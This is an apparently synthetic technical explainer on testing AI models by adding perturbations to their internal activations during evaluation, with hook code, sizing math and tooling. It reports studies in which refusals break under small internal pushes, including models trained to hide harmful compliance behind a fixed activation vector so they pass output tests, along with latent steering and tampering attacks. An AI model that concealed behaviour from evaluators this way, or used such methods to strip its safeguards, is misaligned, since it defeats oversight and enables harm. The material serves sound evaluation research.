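# Testing the robustness of AI models by perturbing their internal representations during evaluation

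## What it means to perturb a model from the inside during a test

In internal perturbation testing, the tester alters an AI model's intermediate calculations while the model answers a test question, then scores the answer as usual. Most evaluations do not alter these calculations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators writing questions or scenarios, giving them to the model and analysing its responses. A perturbation test uses the same questions and scoring, but the tester also runs each question a second time with some of the numbers inside the model shifted by a controlled amount. The result is the difference between the two scores.

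Much of the vocabulary for perturbing a model's internal representations comes from research into how language models recall facts. Safety researchers now apply the same procedure to models' refusals of harmful requests.

### From prompt to answer

A tokenizer cuts the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le", so the prompt has nine tokens. The model then looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding.

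The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (often "MLP"), which works on each token's vector separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as

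$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of the attention part and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward part. A vector that a layer computes for one token is called an activation. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives this as the reason that the vector each token carries through the model is called the "residual stream". At any point, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

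After the last layer, the model converts the stream of the final token ("of") into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Seattle" gets most of the probability. To write a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure.

### The basic operation

Someone who holds the weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) can interrupt this calculation at many points: at the embeddings, in the residual stream after any layer, or at the output of a single attention or feed-forward part before it joins the stream. The basic operation is the same everywhere:

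$$h' = h + \delta$$

The tester picks a layer and one or more tokens, adds a vector $\delta$ to the activation $h$ there, and runs the remaining layers on the result, $h' = h + \delta$. The prompt and the weights don't change.

The additive structure explains why such a push can reach the answer at all. Suppose the tester adds $\delta$ after layer $k$ of a model with $L$ layers. The stream that comes out at the top is then

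$$h'^{(L)} = h^{(k)} + \delta + \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \left( a'^{(l)} + m'^{(l)} \right)$$

where the primes mark outputs that may differ from those of the undisturbed run. So $\delta$ arrives at the output directly, as a term in the sum, and also indirectly, through every later layer that reads the altered stream. It need not survive intact. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear information out of the stream by writing its negative, and a later layer may do the same to part of $\delta$.

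Most of this report relies on a comparison from Meng and colleagues. In their clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. In their corrupted run, which this report calls a perturbed run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model then continues processing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which mainly uses the open six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, reports results for the prompt above. The text of the question is identical in both runs, but the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 in the clean run to 0.001 with noise on the subject.

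That case is unusually clear-cut. Meng and colleagues measured an average drop of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, two more recent open models that send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks.

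### How this differs from changing the prompt or the weights

Testers already vary prompts by introducing typos, paraphrasing the question, or trying jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. These changes also move the model's activations. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked six kinds of damaged input, including typos and shuffled words, through small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. They found that the different kinds leave distinguishable traces inside the model, which output scores only partly capture. But a tester who inserts a typo can't control how far or in which direction the activations move, and may also change the meaning of the question. Adding a vector $\delta$ directly to the activations, $h' = h + \delta$, lets the tester set both the length and the direction of the change without altering the question.

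Perturbing a model's internal state is less realistic than perturbing its input. Any user can make a typo, but there may be no text that would put the model into the state $h + \delta$. Fluent output doesn't show that the state is realistic, because a model can write coherent sentences from an internal state that it might never reach by itself. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) concede this about their own experiments in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*.

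Testers can also change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does this by continuing the model's training on new examples, and pruning does it by setting some of the weights to zero. Both changes persist for every later prompt. A perturbation of the activations lasts only as long as the run, so each test item can serve as its own control. Jiang and colleagues used both fine-tuning and activation perturbation, but they treat fine-tuning mainly as confirmation, because perturbing activations identifies the responsible layer and requires neither a training loop nor harmful answers to train on.

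### Why anyone does it

The main argument concerns what a passed test is worth. Let $X$ be all the prompts that anyone could send and $T$ the ones that the evaluators tried. Then

$$\max_{x \in T} \text{harm}(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} \text{harm}(x)$$

The worst answer a model gives in a test is a lower bound on how bad its answers can be, and the test doesn't show how much worse they can get. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds against relying on prompts alone. Evaluators can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different strings of only 20 tokens. They have to guess which prompts matter, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that such guesses have missed jailbreaks, adversarial inputs,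 and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

To show how much a model's behavior under perturbation can differ from its ordinary behavior, Jiang and colleagues altered three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They trained each to keep refusing harmful requests in ordinary use but comply when a tester adds one fixed vector at one middle layer. The vector is 6% as long as a typical activation there. On direct harmful requests, the altered models looked at least as safe as the originals. A classifier that read their activations without changing them also classified the altered and original models the same way. Adding a vector of that size in the harmful direction raised the altered Gemma model's compliance from 0.00 to 0.96, while the original stayed at 0.00 under the same perturbation.

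The 0.96 is unsurprising because the training aimed for that outcome. The experiment shows that a model can pass every output test in a reasonable suite and still fail under a small internal perturbation, but it does not show that such models occur in practice. Jiang and colleagues ran their audit on four released safety-trained models, and none showed a large effect. The clearest case was Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful prompts under a 6% push, compared with 8 under a random push of the same length.

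Che and colleagues also appeal to engineering practice. Engineers design a structure to carry several times its expected load because their forecast may be wrong, and an evaluator can likewise push a model's activations harder than any known prompt does. The analogy is a fair reason to use the method, but it doesn't let an evaluator calculate a safety margin. Engineers measure the test load and the expected load in the same unit, whereas there is no known way to convert the length of $\delta$ into the strength of an adversarial prompt. Withstanding a 6% push therefore doesn't establish any particular safety factor for a model. Whether failures under perturbation predict failures on real prompts is an empirical question, and it is the main one that Che and colleagues' study addresses.

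### Three different questions

People run these tests for different purposes, and the choice of $\delta$ depends on the purpose.

One purpose is to measure fragility, or how small an undirected disturbance can be and still change a behaviour, and random noise is the natural tool for this. A behaviour is fragile if slight noise removes it while the model otherwise works normally. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) frames safety training in these terms. It reports that refusals lack local robustness even in well-aligned models, and collects 4,862 successful attacks across eight of them.

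A tester may instead want to find the worst behaviour that a perturbation of a given length can cause, and so use an algorithm to search for the most damaging $\delta$ of that length. The result can differ sharply from that of a fragility test on the same model with a perturbation of the same length. Jiang and colleagues ran such a search on their altered models and got harmful compliance on 54 to 86% of prompts (3 to 48% for the originals). Random perturbations of matched size never got above 12%, so a tester who tried only noise would have judged the altered models robust.

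The remaining question is whether a particular internal state causes the score. To test this, researchers usually replace an activation with one saved from another run, which they call activation patching. This is still $h' = h + \delta$, with $\delta = h_{\text{other}} - h$. Meng and colleagues used it in a third run on prompts like the Space Needle one. They left the noise on the subject, restored the clean activation at a single token and layer, and checked whether the right answer returned. At the best early site, layer 15 at the last token of the subject, restoring that one vector recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points on average. Jiang and colleagues used a similar method to study refusals, copying activations from the altered models into the untouched originals. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.00 to 0.17 in Gemma, from 0.02 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.13 to 0.43 in Qwen. The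 same logic applies when $\delta$ is a steering vector, a direction researchers have linked to a concept, such as the model's recognition that it is being tested.

A successful patch can show that a state carries information the answer depends on, but not that the behaviour is stored there or that nothing else could produce it. Lu and colleagues could restore a fact in both of their models by patching a whole layer's output. In Qwen3, about half of the recovery traced to one sub-network, but in Mixtral the sub-network they had singled out did worse than others active in the same layer. Hase and colleagues found that patching hardly helps to show where to edit a model to change a fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the patching results explained a further 0.1%.

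### Who can run such a test

The tester must be able to change a model's internal values as it runs, not just read them. Casper and colleagues divide outside auditors' access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts and reads answers. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal values. Neither level allows attacks on the model's internal states, but white-box access does, as does an arrangement that lets the auditor run any process on the model without being able to copy its weights.

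Developers can perturb their own models, and anyone with suitable hardware can perturb a model whose weights are public, but customers who use a model through a company's interface cannot. Independent evaluators of closed models depend on whatever access they can negotiate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to internals as highly limited and subject to the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and reserves white-box access for the highest, which would suit, for example, models whose capabilities have increased sharply.

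The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI pushes for more access. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators adequate access, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes activations and gradients as examples in its summary. An evaluator who could only read activations still couldn't run the tests described here, which require changing them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluation nonprofit METR access close to that of its own risk assessors but withheld the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An evaluator who doesn't know how the layers are arranged would probably need the developer's help to perturb a chosen one. For now the published experiments rely heavily on small open models. The altered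 models of Jiang and colleagues have two to three billion parameters, and those of Che and colleagues have eight billion.

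## Adding perturbed runs to an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite already has items (prompts, each with a scoring rule) and the code that sends them to the model. To add perturbed runs, the tester puts that code inside a loop over the perturbations.

The loop relies on hooks, which are functions that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the model finishes its calculation. A hook can replace that part's output, here with the output plus $\delta$. A programmer could instead replace the layer with a modified copy, but the Steering Vectors library avoids this because doing so requires new code for every type of layer and changes the model's architecture.

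```
for item in items:
    text = generate(model, item.prompt, decoding_seed)
    store(item, "clean", text, grade(grader, item, text))

for site, kind, size, seed in all_combinations:
    for item in items:
        delta = make_delta(kind, site, size, seed, item)
        hook  = register_hook(model, site, tokens, add=delta)
        text  = generate(model, item.prompt, decoding_seed)
        remove(hook)
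        store(item, site, kind, size, seed, text,
              grade(grader, item, text))
```

`site` is the layer and the part of the model, `kind` is the type of perturbation (random noise, for example), `size` is the perturbation's length relative to the activation's, and `seed` fixes the random draw. Storing the text along with the score lets the tester correct a grading mistake without repeating the runs. The removal step has to run even if generation crashes, because otherwise the old hook stays in place and the next perturbation is added on top of it.

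### Choosing the site

A perturbation of the embeddings passes through every layer, and the tester can confine it to particular words, as Meng and colleagues did with "The Space Needle". It suits questions about how the model reads its input. Perturbing a token's residual stream after layer 15 leaves the first 15 layers' computation for that token unchanged, so it tests how the later layers handle an altered state. A steering vector usually comes from the residual stream at one layer, and the tester would normally add it back at that layer.

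Adding $\delta$ to the output of a feed-forward part (MLP) often gives the same result as adding it to the stream after that layer, because the stream is a running sum. Adding $\delta$ to the attention output differs slightly, because in most models the MLP of the same layer then receives it in its input too. Gemma 2 rescales each part's output before adding it to the stream, so both statements apply to it only if the hook comes after the rescaling. An MLP output is often a much shorter vector than the stream, so a perturbation set to 6% of the MLP output's length is weaker than one set to 6% of the stream's length. A tester therefore has to report which vector the percentage refers to.

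Perturbing all layers at once also changes what a given perturbation size means. Adding the same $\delta$ at each of 32 layers adds $32\,\delta$ to the final stream, not counting how later layers respond to the change. Independent random vectors of equal length partly cancel, so their sum is about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times as long as one of them. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open-source library for such interventions, includes an all-layer example that adds the embedding of "happy" or "sad" to every MLP output of a small story-writing model at each step of the story. This is a reasonable way to change a story's tone, but a tester who wants to find where a model is weak needs to perturb one layer at a time.

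### Choosing the tokens

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, then produces its answer one token per pass. To avoid recalculating the earlier tokens each time, the software keeps a key vector and a value vector for every token in every layer. These vectors make up the key-value cache, which the attention mechanism uses when processing later tokens.

An early change persists in the cache. If the tester adds $\delta$ after layer 15 during the prompt pass and then removes the hook, every token of the answer still attends to the keys and values that layers 16 and above computed from the altered stream. The change can also persist through the text. If the perturbation turns the first word of a refusal into "Sure", the model has to continue from "Sure". To separate the two effects, the tester can give the clean model the prompt plus the altered opening. If the clean model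 also complies, the altered words are enough to explain the rest of the answer.

The tester can perturb the prompt tokens only, a single generated token or every generated token. Perturbing only the prompt tests how the model responds after misreading a request. Perturbing only the first generated token tests how much of the answer depends on its opening. Perturbing every generated token is usually the harshest test, but it perturbs long answers more than short ones.

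The same script can run two different experiments depending on whether the cache is on, so the code has to keep track of which pass it is in. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, part of the documentation for the widely used TransformerLens library, describes the residual stream as an array with axes for batch, token position and vector entry. With the cache on, the position axis covers the full prompt in the first pass but only a single token in each later pass, so a hook that edits position 5 has nothing to edit after the first pass. With the cache off, the model recalculates all tokens at every step, so a hook that fires only on the first pass directly affects only the first generated token and can influence later tokens only through the text.

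For random noise, the tester also decides whether to add the same $\delta$ at every token or draw a new one each time. Attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. A shared shift survives the averaging, whereas independent shifts $\delta_i$ of equal length partly cancel:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\delta = \delta, \qquad \Big\lVert \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i \Big\rVert \approx \lVert\delta\rVert \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

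If attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens, averaging shrinks the independent shifts to about a tenth of their length. The formula is only a rough guide because it leaves out the rescaling and matrix multiplication that the model applies before averaging. It suggests that fresh noise is a gentler test than fixed noise of the same nominal size.

### Checks that catch broken code

With $\delta = 0$ and the hook in place, the output must match the clean output token for token. If it doesn't, the hook is doing something besides adding $\delta$. For example, code that expects a single array can fail or edit the wrong thing when part of a model returns several arrays together. Attention does this, according to the documentation of *nnsight*, another library for editing activations.

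A hook that never runs would also pass this check. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an IBM plug-in for the inference engine vLLM, notes that ordinary PyTorch hooks run only in "eager mode", where the software issues each calculation separately. For speed, vLLM normally replays a recorded sequence of calculations instead. The tester should therefore also save the activation before and after the addition ($h$ and $h'$) and compare $\lVert h' - h \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ with the intended size. The hook should change nothing at tokens outside the target.

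This measurement also reveals two other problems. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values are about 0.4 to 0.8% apart, so rounding can erase part of a 0.1% perturbation. An inference engine may also reuse cached keys and values from an earlier request with the same prompt. If the clean run came first, the perturbed run can skip the tokens that the hook should have altered, so the tester should turn this reuse off.

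The random draws need checking as well. Wu and colleagues demonstrate "a basic robustness check" by adding noise to the first four tokens of a Space Needle prompt in GPT-2. Their example code draws the noise with `torch.rand`, which returns numbers between 0 and 1. Because every entry is positive, any two draws point in similar directions (their cosine similarity is about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A tester who copied the example and ran five seeds would test roughly one direction five times. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise, which averages zero, so draws with many entries are nearly perpendicular to one another.

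Finally, the clean and perturbed runs must use the same decoding method. Under ordinary sampling, two clean runs of one prompt can differ, and the tester might mistake this random variation for an effect of the perturbation. The tester can avoid this by using deterministic decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or by giving both runs the same random seed. Even deterministic output can vary a little on a busy server, because grouping requests differently changes the rounding. Repeating the clean runs at the end measures that variation and exposes any hook that the code failed to remove.

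### Why the grader stays unperturbed

Many suites use a second language model to grade the answers. If the perturbation also reaches the grader, evaluators can't tell from a changed score whether the tested model answered differently or the grader misjudged the same answer. This mistake is easy to make when a model grades its own answers, because the hook that applies the perturbation may still be in place when grading starts. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a suite of attacks on open models, uses a separate model to grade harmful answers, either GPT-4o-mini or a fine-tuned Gemma.

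Even an unperturbed grader can misgrade a perturbed model's answers. One of the modified Llama models in TamperBench failed to give the letter of its choice in 22% of multiple-choice responses, often writing out the option instead, and a simple text-matching grader marked these wrong. When Hossain and colleagues regraded the responses with a language model, the score rose from 18% to 24%, still far below the 40% or more of comparable models. The two graders agreed 98.4% of the time overall, so text matching was adequate for most models, but a tester should read a sample of perturbed answers before relying on text matching.

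### What a full run costs

Take a suite of 200 items and test it at 8 layers, with 5 sizes, 3 perturbation types and 5 seeds:

$$200 \times 8 \times 5 \times 3 \times 5 = 120{,}000 \text{ perturbed generations}$$

The clean runs add only 200 to the total. A capability check, which runs neutral tasks under the same perturbations, doubles the total if it also has 200 items. Searching for the worst perturbation takes even more compute, because each search runs the model many times before it generates the answer that is scored.

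At 300 tokens per answer, the 120,000 generations total 36 million tokens. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own systems, gives 100 tokens per second as an example of naive speed and puts the speed needed for work on large frontier models in the tens of thousands. The suite would take 100 hours at 100 tokens per second and one hour at 10,000.

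A fixed steering vector with deterministic decoding gives the same answer for every seed. If one of the three types is a steering vector, it needs only one seed instead of five, which cuts the total number of runs to 88,000.

A pilot reduces the number of generations further. The tester could run 40 items at all 8 layers with the middle and largest sizes, all three perturbation types and one seed, which makes 1,920 generations. If perturbing a layer has no effect even at the largest size, the tester drops that layer. If the score collapses at the middle size, the main run needs smaller sizes. If three layers and three sizes remain for each type, the main run takes 27,000 generations, and the total including the pilot is 28,920, about 24% of the full grid.

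The pilot items should not reappear in the main run. The layer with the largest effect among the eight leads partly by chance, and scoring it again on the same items would keep that advantage in the result. Dropping layers also narrows the conclusion, because the pilot can miss a weakness that takes more than 40 items to detect. The tester can save further runs by adding seeds only where the result is still uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that stops evaluation runs once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

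### Software for small and large models

Open libraries already provide most of this code. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a redesign of a library that had rewritten every model in its own code. The new version keeps the implementation from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and attaches hook points with uniform names across 48 architectures, so a tester can use the same name for the same place in different model families. Upgrading can change the length of an activation, because the old loader adjusted the weights by default, for example by centring what each layer writes to the stream, and the new one does not. A perturbation size chosen in one version may therefore not carry over to the other. The release could not yet spread a model over several devices, but the reference page for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* now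 lists a setting for this.

With nnsight, the tester writes each change as ordinary Python and can reach individual generation steps. The same code runs on a laptop or on NDIF, a remote service for models that the user can't host. With pyvene, the tester lists the sites and types of intervention in a configuration that others can reuse. Wu and colleagues used it to reproduce Meng and colleagues' main result in about 20 lines. They acknowledged that this flexibility makes pyvene slower, and in 2024 they listed running it across several machines as future work. *AI Steerability 360*, by IBM's Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), covers prompts, weights, activations and decoding in one toolkit, which would help a tester compare an internal perturbation with a change of prompt.

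The clearest evidence that these methods work on large models comes from AISI's *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for vLLM that reads activations and applies steering vectors. Its developers timed it on models up to the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5, where testing three lie detectors on 371 samples took 4 minutes 26 seconds on four machines with four GPUs each. That test read activations but didn't change them. On a 30-billion-parameter model, vLLM-Lens collected activations 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers ran these comparisons on the cluster they had tuned vLLM-Lens for, and they note that a forthcoming version of nnsight roughly matches its speed on a single GPU.

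vLLM-Lens applies a vector only to the request that specifies it, which is useful for perturbation tests because clean and perturbed runs can share a batch. A grader on the same server is also unaffected as long as its requests include no vector. The plug-in works only on the residual stream, so perturbing an attention output takes extra code. Ko and colleagues' plug-in also lets a request override the steering settings, and it adds the vector inside vLLM's recorded calculations, which avoids the slower eager mode. They don't report timings on very large models.

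AISI also maintains Inspect, an open-source toolkit for building, running and scoring evaluations. AISI's June 2026 Engineering Playbook describes the infrastructure around Inspect in five layers, one of which, "Scale", covers hosting and researching the largest open-weight models. According to Cooney's *vLLM-lens* documentation, the plug-in registers itself with Inspect when installed. An Inspect evaluation can then send a steering vector with an ordinary request, along with the model layers, token positions and scale to use, so the tester can keep the existing items and scoring code.

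### TamperBench: scoring harm and capability together

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to measure how well open models keep refusing harmful requests after someone tampers with them. They tested 21 models with nine attacks. For each pair of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and scored every trial for harm and for capability. The harm score $H$, from a test called StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. The capability score $U$ is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then reported the setting $c$ that solves

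$$\max_c \; H(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(c) \ge 0.9\,U_0$$

where $U_0$ is the score of the untouched model. All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack.

The capability limit changes the result considerably. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harm without it, fully fine-tuning Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with a dangerous request but be too damaged to give useful help. The same limit suits perturbed activations, because a strong enough perturbation can damage any model. MMLU-Pro is an imperfect but fairly good proxy for general ability. When scores on it fell by at least 10%, scores on four other capability tests also fell that much in 79 to 89% of cases.

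Eight of the nine attacks in TamperBench fine-tune the model, six with harmful aims and two on harmless data. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and perturbs the model's embeddings during the run to draw out a harmful answer. On models with seven to eight billion parameters, it raised harm comparatively little, while the most effective fine-tuning attack had the highest score in 14 of the 21 models. The headline figure of 0.74 therefore mainly reflects fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, only with fine-tuning attacks, so the suite has no results yet on how models of that size respond to internal perturbations.

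## Measuring the size of a perturbation and choosing the layer

Every perturbed run needs a perturbation size and a layer, and neither setting carries over easily from one model to another. Noise that strongly disrupts one model may barely affect another, and the same perturbation can have quite different effects at two layers of a single model.

### Why equal noise settings are not equal tests

To make Gaussian noise, a tester draws each of the $d$ entries of $\delta$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each entry adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared length, which gives

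$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = d\,\sigma^2, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

The approximation is close because random variation averages out across thousands of entries. With 4,096 entries, the length typically varies by about 1% between draws.

The choice of $\sigma$ therefore fixes the length of the noise, while the length of the activation depends on the model. Suppose a tester uses $\sigma = 0.01$ on two invented models. Model A's activations have 4,096 entries and a length of 10. The noise is about $0.01 \times 64 = 0.64$ long, so its relative size $\varepsilon$ is 6.4%. Model B's activations have 3,584 entries and a length of 400, so the noise is about 0.60 long and $\varepsilon$ is 0.15%. If model A stops refusing and model B doesn't, B looks more robust, but the noise added to A was about 43 times as large relative to its activations.

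Published figures suggest that noise of similar size can damage one model far more than another. An appendix to *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* compares noise with and without rescaling to suit each model. Unscaled noise with $\sigma = 1$ has a length of about 64 in Llama-3.1-8B and 60 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The appendix measures the damage by perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable. Unscaled noise raised the average perplexity of the answers from 886 to 623,489 in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and from 4.0 to 6.5 in the corresponding Qwen model.

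The simplest explanation is that Qwen's activation vectors are much longer, so noise of nearly the same length is smaller relative to them. The Llama averages are rough, because a mean perplexity of 886 is far too high for ordinary fluent text and a few odd answers probably dominate it. Still, under the same noise setting, perplexity rose about 700-fold in Llama and 1.6-fold in Qwen.

### Scales for the size of a perturbation

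An absolute size, such as $\sigma = 0.01$ or $\lVert\delta\rVert = 5$, is the easiest to set and reproduce. It works well for comparing directions at one layer of one model. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used it on the smallest GPT-2 model, lengthening each perturbation in steps of 0.5 up to 50. They also report that activations there have a typical length of about 56, which readers need in order to compare the results with those for another model. Relative to that length, the largest perturbation has a size of about 0.9. The same absolute size is usually a smaller relative change in later layers, because the residual stream tends to get longer as the layers add to it.

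The relative size $\varepsilon = \lVert\delta\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$ corrects for this, which matters because most current models rescale the stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward part processes it. Doubling both $h$ and $\delta$ therefore changes neither the rescaled input nor the part's output. If only $h$ doubles, the same $\delta$ counts for roughly half as much.

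However, $\varepsilon$ depends on which length goes into the denominator. In many models, the first token's activation is far longer than the others. If a prompt has nine tokens, and the first has an activation of length 400 while the other eight have activations of length 10, the average length is about 53. A perturbation of 6% of that average has length 3.2, which is less than 1% of the first token's activation and 32% of any other's. Testers can avoid this by computing $\varepsilon$ separately for each token, or by leaving out the first token.

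A few very large entries in an activation vector can also make $\varepsilon$ understate how much the noise disturbs the other entries. Suppose an activation has length 100, and two of its entries account for a length of 99. The other entries together have a length of $\sqrt{100^2 - 99^2} \approx 14$. Random noise of length 6 gives an $\varepsilon$ of 6%, but it falls almost entirely on those other entries and amounts to 43% of their length.

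The effect of a perturbation also depends on its direction. A perturbation that points the same way as $h$ only stretches it, and the rescaling removes the stretch before the next part of the model receives it. Adding $0.5\,h$ therefore has little immediate effect, while a perpendicular perturbation of the same length can have a large one. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular to $h$, but steering vectors may not be, so part of a steering vector's length may have little effect.

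Rotation deals with this by turning the activation without changing its length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use the formula

$$h(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,h + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert h\rVert\,u$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle and $u$ is a vector of length 1, made by taking the chosen direction and removing whatever part of it runs along $h$. Simple addition also turns the activation. Adding a perpendicular $\delta$ of relative size $\varepsilon$ turns it by $\arctan \varepsilon$, but also makes it longer by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$:

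| Relative size of a perpendicular addition | Angle turned | New length (old length = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3.4° | 1.002 |
| 0.20 | 11.3° | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 26.6° | 1.12 |
| 1.00 | 45.0° | 1.41 |
| 2.00 | 63.4° | 2.24 |

For perturbations of a few percent, the two methods are practically the same. For larger ones, rotation isolates the effect of direction because it keeps length fixed, but this also means it can't test the effect of changing length.

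The angle of a perturbation is also hard to judge without knowing how far apart a model's ordinary activations are. Giglemiani and colleagues found that activations from two unrelated prompts in GPT-2 are about 40 apart on average, which corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees if both vectors have length 56. In a model whose activations all point in similar directions, rotating an activation by 42 degrees could take it far outside the range that real text produces. A tester can measure the typical angle between activations from unrelated prompts at the chosen layer and report it next to the perturbation's angle.

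Calibration by effect takes another approach. The tester chooses how much the perturbation should change the model's ordinary predictions and then looks for the size that does it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean next-token probabilities $P$ and the perturbed ones $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the clean model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the perturbation moves these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. If it moves them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37.

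The tester could run both versions of the model over some neutral passages, say from an encyclopedia, lengthen $\delta$ until the average divergence reaches 0.1, and then use that length in the evaluation. During calibration, the tester should give both versions the same fixed text. If each version generates its own continuation, the texts drift apart, and the divergence depends on how long the continuations are.

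Holding the effect on neutral text constant lets a tester check whether refusals break before ordinary predictions do. The capability limit in TamperBench serves a similar purpose but uses multiple-choice accuracy instead of KL divergence. Calibration by effect is a poor way to compare the overall fragility of two models, because it offsets the difference by applying a larger perturbation to the more robust model. It can also fail badly for a direction that matters only in certain situations. A steering vector for refusal may hardly change predictions on an encyclopedia passage, so the search would keep lengthening it, and the evaluation would then apply a very large perturbation to the requests where it does matter.

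### How large is a "minor" shift?

The attack in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, called the Activation Steering Attack, shows why the choice of scale needs care. The abstract describes the shifts that break refusals as "minor". In the 2025 version, the attack starts from a vector $\delta$, which may be random, and rescales it before adding it to the activation $h$:

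$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stand for the mean and standard deviation of a vector's own entries. The rescaled $\delta'$ has the same mean and the same standard deviation as $h$. Those two numbers determine a vector's length, because the squares of $d$ entries always add up to $d$ times the squared mean plus the variance. So

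$$\lVert\delta'\rVert^2 = d\left(\mu(h)^2 + \sigma(h)^2\right) = \lVert h\rVert^2$$

and $\varepsilon = 1$ for every model, layer and prompt. The perturbation is exactly as long as the activation it joins.

If the entries of $h$ have a mean near zero, a random $\delta'$ is nearly perpendicular to $h$. Because the two vectors are equally long, adding $\delta'$ turns the activation by about $\arctan 1 = 45$ degrees and makes it about 1.41 times as long. If the mean is further from zero, $h$ and $\delta'$ share a component and the angle is smaller. For example, it is about 39 degrees when the mean is half as large as the standard deviation.

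The push is as long as the activation itself, so calling its length "minor" is misleading. It is almost 17 times as long as the 6% perturbation that Jiang and colleagues used. In GPT-2, it would move an activation further than replacing it with the activation from an unrelated prompt, which lies at a relative distance of about 0.7. The attack targeted other models, where the distances may differ, but a push of this relative length would be a large change in any of them.

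The word better describes the damage to fluency. With the rescaling, the average perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers was 702, compared with 886 without perturbation, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 4.0 to 7.8. The rescaling also gives every model the same $\varepsilon$, which is an advantage over a fixed $\sigma$. But a success at $\varepsilon = 1$ doesn't show that a push of 1% or 6% would have worked. The attack's gradient-based variant uses the same rescaling.

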